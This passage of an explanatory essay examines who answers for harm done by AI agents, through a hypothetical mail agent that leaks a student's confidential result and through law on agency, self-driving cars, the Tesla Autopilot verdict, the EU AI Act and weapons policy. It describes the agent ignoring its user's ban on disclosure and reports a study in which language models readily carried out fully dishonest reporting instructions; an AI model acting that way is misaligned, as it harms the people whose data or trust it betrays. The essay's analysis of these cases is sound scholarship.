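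Lena is entitled to ask Ana for an answer because the duty was meant to protect people like her, and she keeps that right even if Ana can't reconstruct why the agent wrote what it did. She may also demand an answer from the provider if the agent failed to follow adequate instructions. Ana and the provider may then each owe her a full answer. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that more responsibility for the provider means less for Ana.

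The appeal to roles keeps answerability from extending to everyone who had an earlier opportunity to prevent the leak. Ana's brother could have told her to buy a better agent, but he isn't answerable because he had no duty to protect Lena's work. A harder objection to answer is that strict answerability requires too little of Ana. She could give a complete and honest justification, and Lena would still have lost her result. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is a separate matter, which their theory doesn't settle.

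Van de Poel and Sand argue for a similar duty to explain, but on different grounds. They think that blame requires control, but that we may ask someone to account for an action whenever we reasonably suspect they controlled it. If a man suddenly slaps a friend during a conversation, she may ask him why. If a medical condition caused the movement, she shouldn't blame him, but she was still right to ask.

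### Responsibility before control

Van de Poel and Sand also argue that people can sometimes take responsibility for things they don't yet control. They imagine a woman who decides to make the traffic in her neighbourhood safer. At first she can't put in traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so others couldn't reasonably assign her the task. But she can take it on herself if she has good reason to think she can gain the control she needs, perhaps by organising her neighbours or getting elected to the city council.

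Ana might similarly promise Lena at the start of the project that their results will stay private. If she doesn't yet know how to keep the agent from revealing them, her promise commits her to finding out. She doesn't have to guarantee success in every circumstance. The director of a bus company has to hire qualified drivers and maintain the vehicles, but she can fulfil her responsibility for passengers' safety and still lose a bus in a freak storm. If Ana finds she can't control the agent well enough even in normal circumstances, she should stop using it for research mail.

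This reversal works only for forward-looking responsibility, because nobody can gain control over a leak that has already happened. It also requires that the person accept the responsibility voluntarily. A provider can't make Ana morally responsible for its model's training by putting a sentence in its terms of service, since she has no realistic prospect of controlling how the model is trained.

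### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people may be blamed even if they had only limited control over what it did. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

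One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. After ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming "pilot error" leaves out how automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they had to take over.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine.

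A provider could easily turn Ana into a crumple zone by adding a line to every reply saying that she has "reviewed this message for confidential content", even though the provider knows she can't review every reply. If Lena's result leaked, the line would draw attention away from the missing filter.

Strict answerability could have the same effect in practice, though its defenders intend the opposite. They separate owing an answer from deserving blame, and they require the provider to answer too. But Lena knows where Ana's office is, while the provider may offer Lena only a web form. The order in which parties answer matters more than Baum and colleagues suggest when they treat it as a manageable question of governance, because people may settle on a culprit after hearing from only one party.

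### Cheating through a machine

Users can also try to avoid responsibility by delegating to machines. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so overstating a roll earned them more. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

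| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on data the participant chose | About half |
| A machine with a goal the participant set | 12 to 16% |

To cheat with rules, a participant had to write a rule that reported a two as a six. With the dial, he could ask for more profit and leave the misreporting to the machine. The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or chose to. Some may not have realised how much a middle setting would distort the reports, so the last figure may include people who didn't clearly intend to cheat.

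Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models. Participants didn't always ask the machines for more cheating than they asked of people, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it. So when Ana replaces a human assistant with software, she may lose the check provided by someone who refuses to lie.

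Delegation may also protect the person who delegates from punishment. In a 2012 experiment, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found that people who left an unfair decision to someone else were punished less for it, while the person who made the decision was punished more. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl compared human and machine delegates. Their results suggest that decision-makers escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

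This is consistent with the study of car crashes. Those drivers shared control with the machine and had made visible mistakes of their own, whereas someone who delegates a decision may be far away when it goes wrong. People therefore seem to assign blame partly according to how visible a person's contribution is, which is a poor guide to how much blame she deserves.

The die experiments are also relevant to the knowledge condition. Suppose Ana tells her agent to "impress the other group" and prefers not to know how it does so. She can truthfully say she never told it to reveal Lena's result. But she chose a vague goal that gave it a reason to, and she could easily have asked what it was going to write.

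### Five versions of the leak

The message to the other university may be the same in all five cases below, but the reasons for blaming Ana or the provider depend on what each did beforehand.

| What happened before the leak | Ana | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Ana never told the agent that the result was confidential | To blame, if she could easily have done so | Must explain why the agent didn't ask |
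| Ana banned disclosure, but the agent ignored the ban | Owes Lena an answer, but has a good one | To blame, if it knew of the fault or tested too little |
| The provider had clearly warned her that the ban covered only attachments | To blame, if she carried on regardless | Less to blame, though it must explain the weak ban |
| An update switched on "share project news" without telling her | Owes Lena an answer, but probably not to blame | To blame for the default |
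| Both took every reasonable precaution | Owes Lena an answer | Owes Lena an answer |

The theories disagree most about the last case. Matthias would see a responsibility gap if the agent's own learning caused the leak. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it a blameless harm if the remaining risk was acceptable. Porter would attribute the leak to both Ana and the provider, but would blame neither if the delegation had a good enough purpose. Baum and colleagues would still require both to answer to Lena when she questions them, even if neither is to blame. These last three views are compatible, and together they seem to describe the case better than the claim that there is a responsibility gap.

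The second case changes if Ana has seen the agent break the ban before. Her instructions are the same, but she now knows they don't work, so continuing to rely on them would be negligent. The fourth changes if the provider announced the update in a message she deleted unread. She then had a chance to learn about the new default, although the provider had no good reason to make her search for it.

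A warning can give Ana knowledge without giving her control. Sparrow thinks a manufacturer that discloses a weapon's limits passes responsibility to whoever decides to use it anyway. That is plausible if the user has a real choice. If Ana could have answered research mail herself, the provider's warning about attachments gave her a good reason to do so. But if her university required her to use the agent for all her mail and wouldn't let her change its settings, she knew about a danger she couldn't avoid. She could still have told Lena and complained to the university, which would then owe Lena an answer as well.

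## How does the law decide who was in control?

Besides an explanation, Lena may want money for the extra year her thesis now needs. A court couldn't decide her claim by asking whether Ana or the provider controlled the agent, because the law has several tests of control. Lawmakers and judges developed them for different problems, and they often give different answers about who was in control.

### The chauffeur and the taxi driver

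Agency law covers people who act for others, such as estate agents and company directors. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises the American version, which judges developed case by case. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows that she agrees to another person, the agent, acting on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent also owes her loyalty. According to Kleinberger's *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (2011), both can agree informally or by implication, so they don't need a written contract. The agent can then change the principal's legal position, according to a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025). For example, if a secretary accepts a booking within his authority, his employer has a contract.

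"Control" in this definition is a right that the principal keeps even if she never uses it. The Restatement's official commentary assumes that she can assess the agent's work, give him new instructions and end his authority. These are nearly the same as the powers to check, instruct and recall that delegated control requires.

A stricter version of the test separates employees from independent contractors. Suppose the woman on her way to the airport employs her chauffeur full time. She may tell him which lane to use, how fast to go and when to wash the car. Because she has the right to control the manner and means of his work, he is her employee, and if he carelessly hits a cyclist, she has to pay for the harm, even if she was asleep in the back. If she takes a taxi instead, she chooses the destination but has no right to tell the driver how to drive. The driver is an independent contractor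 or works for someone else, and she generally owes the cyclist nothing. In unclear cases, courts also consider who supplies the car, how long the job lasts and whether she pays by the hour or by the trip.

Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains agency law by the idea that people who act through others shouldn't escape the consequences of their choices. The chauffeur's employer benefits from his driving, so she also bears its costs, even though it may seem harsh to make her pay for what happened while she slept.

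By this test, a robotaxi rider resembles the taxi customer. Ana is closer to the chauffeur's employer, because she can dictate the length and tone of every reply. But the comparison to an employer is inexact, because the provider can also change how the agent works and a mail program isn't an employee.

### What carries over to software

A program can't agree to act for anyone, which is why Calderonio said that people only activate machines. For the same reason, the Restatement's commentary says that a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. Ana can still act much as a principal would, since she can authorise the program, instruct it and withdraw its access to her mail. But the program can't fill most of the agent's role. A human assistant who secretly took commission from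 a hotel would breach his duty of loyalty, and Ana could sue him, but a program has no such duty.

Treating software as an instrument can bind its user in cases where agency law would not. Suppose Ana sets a limit of 100 euros and her AI agent books a hotel room for 900. If a human assistant had made the booking, the hotel could normally hold her to it only if she had given the hotel reason to think he had the authority. But if the AI agent is her instrument, the booking looks like her own act, as if she had typed the wrong number herself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets programs form contracts even if nobody reviews what they do. Ana might still be able to recover the money from the software's provider if the software ignored her limit.

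For injuries, the same approach can make Ana less liable. An employer has to pay for an employee's negligence even if she wasn't negligent, but a program can't be negligent, so Lena would probably have to show that Ana was careless in choosing, instructing or checking the agent, or that the provider sold a defective product. If courts instead extended the rule about employees to programs, Ana would have to pay for the leak however careful she had been.

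### When nobody is driving

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses "control" much more narrowly, to mean control of a vehicle's motion. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than an individual, is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. A car that steers itself while a driver watches the road, ready to step in, therefore isn't travelling autonomously.

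The government may authorise a vehicle only if it has a feature that lets it travel autonomously, safely and legally in at least some places and conditions. The principles for judging safety must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Some of these features need a *user-in-charge*, a person who sits in the car and could take control but isn't controlling it. She doesn't commit an offence that arises from the way the car drives, so she isn't guilty if it runs a red light while she is reading. In other respects the law treats her as the driver. Her immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so it wouldn't excuse her for being drunk.

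The immunity has limits. The car may issue a *transition demand*, a warning that she must take over by the end of a set period. The government's rules must aim to ensure that she can perceive the warning, including if she has a disability, and that she has time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely until then and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. She loses her immunity when the period ends, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not responding. She is also liable for unpaid tolls, for where the car is parked if she chooses to leave it there, and for its driving if she deliberately tampers with it so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

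If she is prosecuted and relies on the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. She would therefore need reliable records from the car, and the manufacturer may hold them.

For vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, the act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other body responsible for keeping it fit to drive itself. These rules concern regulation and criminal law. Under a separate statute of 2018, an injured person can usually claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then pursue whoever was at fault.

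The UK Parliament's act received royal assent in May 2024, but its definition of autonomous travel was not yet in force. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns Autopilot, a feature that steers the car and keeps it at a distance from other cars but requires the driver to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it.

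According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but didn't sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

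McGee admitted that it was his job to stay in control of the car even with Autopilot on. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the collision or made it less severe by doing so, and that he was better placed than Tesla to do this in the last five seconds. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using it. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

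If the only question had been who controlled the car, McGee would probably have borne all the liability. But the plaintiffs sued Tesla under strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two design defects they alleged: drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, and it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla hadn't warned drivers properly. Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide these claims. She held that McGee's admitted carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to prevent the crash (Stempel, 2025).

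In August 2025, the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. McGee owed nothing under this verdict because he wasn't a defendant. He had settled a separate suit for an undisclosed sum.

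In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, argues against the punitive damages. It says that Autopilot met industry standards, that Tesla had tried to reduce misuse, and that the jury itself had blamed the driver most. It also sees a tension between strict liability, which doesn't require fault, and punishment, which requires a great deal of it. The attorneys general of the three states want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap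 would reduce them from $200 million to just under $130 million.

The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee had a misleading picture of Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

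McGee would have been no better off under the British act. Autopilot wouldn't have qualified for authorisation because it depended on a driver watching the road, which McGee wasn't doing while he looked for his phone. Even in an authorised car, he might have lost the immunity by pressing the accelerator, since someone who is controlling the vehicle isn't a user-in-charge.

### A stop button and someone to press it

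The European Union's AI Act deals with control before anything goes wrong. Suppose Ana's university buys a system to rank applicants for doctoral places. Systems that decide who gets into a university are among those the act treats as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the act's rules on human oversight, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

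- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The words "safe state" matter for a self-driving car on a busy highway. For a system that ranks applicants, stopping safely might mean that no one gets an automatic rejection while the system is off.

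The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

The university is the *deployer*, the person or body using the system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The act's definition, which the German engineering association VDE quotes, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Ana's mail agent probably isn't high-risk in any case, so Article 14 doesn't entitle her to a stop button.

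Making an overseer aware of automation bias also doesn't make her immune to it. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study might have agreed that people trust machines too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. An overseer at the university might understand the software perfectly and still have only an afternoon to check 250 applications. The act's requirement of "support" should include giving her more time if it is to mean much.

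These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Even once they apply, Articles 14 and 26 will set duties for providers and deployers, but other laws will determine whether an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected gets compensation.

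### Judgment instead of control

American policy on autonomous weapons uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told United Nations negotiators in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. They said a person doesn't have to control the weapon manually, but people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

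Suppose a commander sends out a drone that can find and attack radar stations by itself. Under the directive, its design must keep the attack within the area and time the commander intended. If the drone can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must be able to understand its status and have clear procedures for switching it on and off. Senior officials must also approve most weapons of this kind before development begins and again before the military fields them.

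The directive exempts some supervised defences from these reviews, including systems that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. In these cases, the human judgment comes mainly from the commander who decides when to turn the system on.

This standard is close to Roorda's view that commanders can keep control through procedures they follow beforehand. It is also vague, so an army that calls very little judgment "appropriate" could meet it while giving people hardly any influence over an attack. The directive's detailed design rules make that harder, but the directive is internal policy, which the department can revise and, in urgent cases, partly waive. If a drone kills a civilian, the directive doesn't give the family anyone to sue. The law of war still binds the people who order or carry out the attack.

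### Liable and unable to intervene

The table compares the rules on what they mean by control and on whom they hold to account.

| Rule | What counts as control | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| US agency law | The right to direct how someone works, used or not | The employer, for an employee's negligence |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Actual control of the car's motion, or being in a position to take it | The self-driving entity or licensed operator, and sometimes the user-in-charge |
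| US product liability, as in *Benavides* | Control isn't required, only a defect that contributed to the harm | The manufacturer, less the driver's share of the fault |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system, with the authority to do so | The provider and the deployer, to regulators |
| US weapons directive | Judgment about the use of force, much of it in advance | Commanders and operators, under the law of war |

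Under agency law, the test is the right to control, which an employer keeps even if she falls asleep while her chauffeur drives. The British definition of autonomous travel depends instead on what is actually moving the car. The AI Act requires both, since an overseer must have the ability and the authority to reverse a decision.

Several of these rules can make a person liable even though she couldn't have intervened. The sleeping employer is the oldest case. A newer one might be a user-in-charge who switches on her car's self-driving feature and then climbs into the back for a nap. Under the British act, she remains the driver in law until someone else takes her place or the feature switches off. But the immunity covers a person in a position to take control, so she appears to lose it for whatever the car does while she is in the back. That seems fair, because she chose to give up her ability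 to intervene.

The act would be less fair to a user-in-charge who has a stroke just before a transition demand. She can't take over, and her immunity ends with the transition period unless the car fails to respond safely when she doesn't take over. She may still have an ordinary defence based on her medical condition. The act is more lenient towards people who rely on an authorisation that the government has just withdrawn. They keep their protection if they couldn't reasonably have known about the withdrawal.

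The act makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving it and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. A passenger who knowingly takes an unlicensed robotaxi could therefore be guilty, even if the car has no controls for her to use. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. She has a defence if she didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, that the journey was unlicensed.

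Companies can be in the same position. Tesla couldn't have braked McGee's car for him that evening, but it could have made his lock-outs last longer. For the university's ranking system, the AI Act puts the duties on the provider and the university, but the name on each decision is that of the person who oversees the system. She could easily become a moral crumple zone if the system turns out to be biased.

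Lena may not need to sue Ana. Ana is an employee, and her university has the right to direct how she does her job, even if it rarely tells professors how to answer their mail. If she carelessly failed to tell the agent that Lena's result was confidential, a court could apply the old rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work and make the university pay, although nobody in its administration had seen the message.
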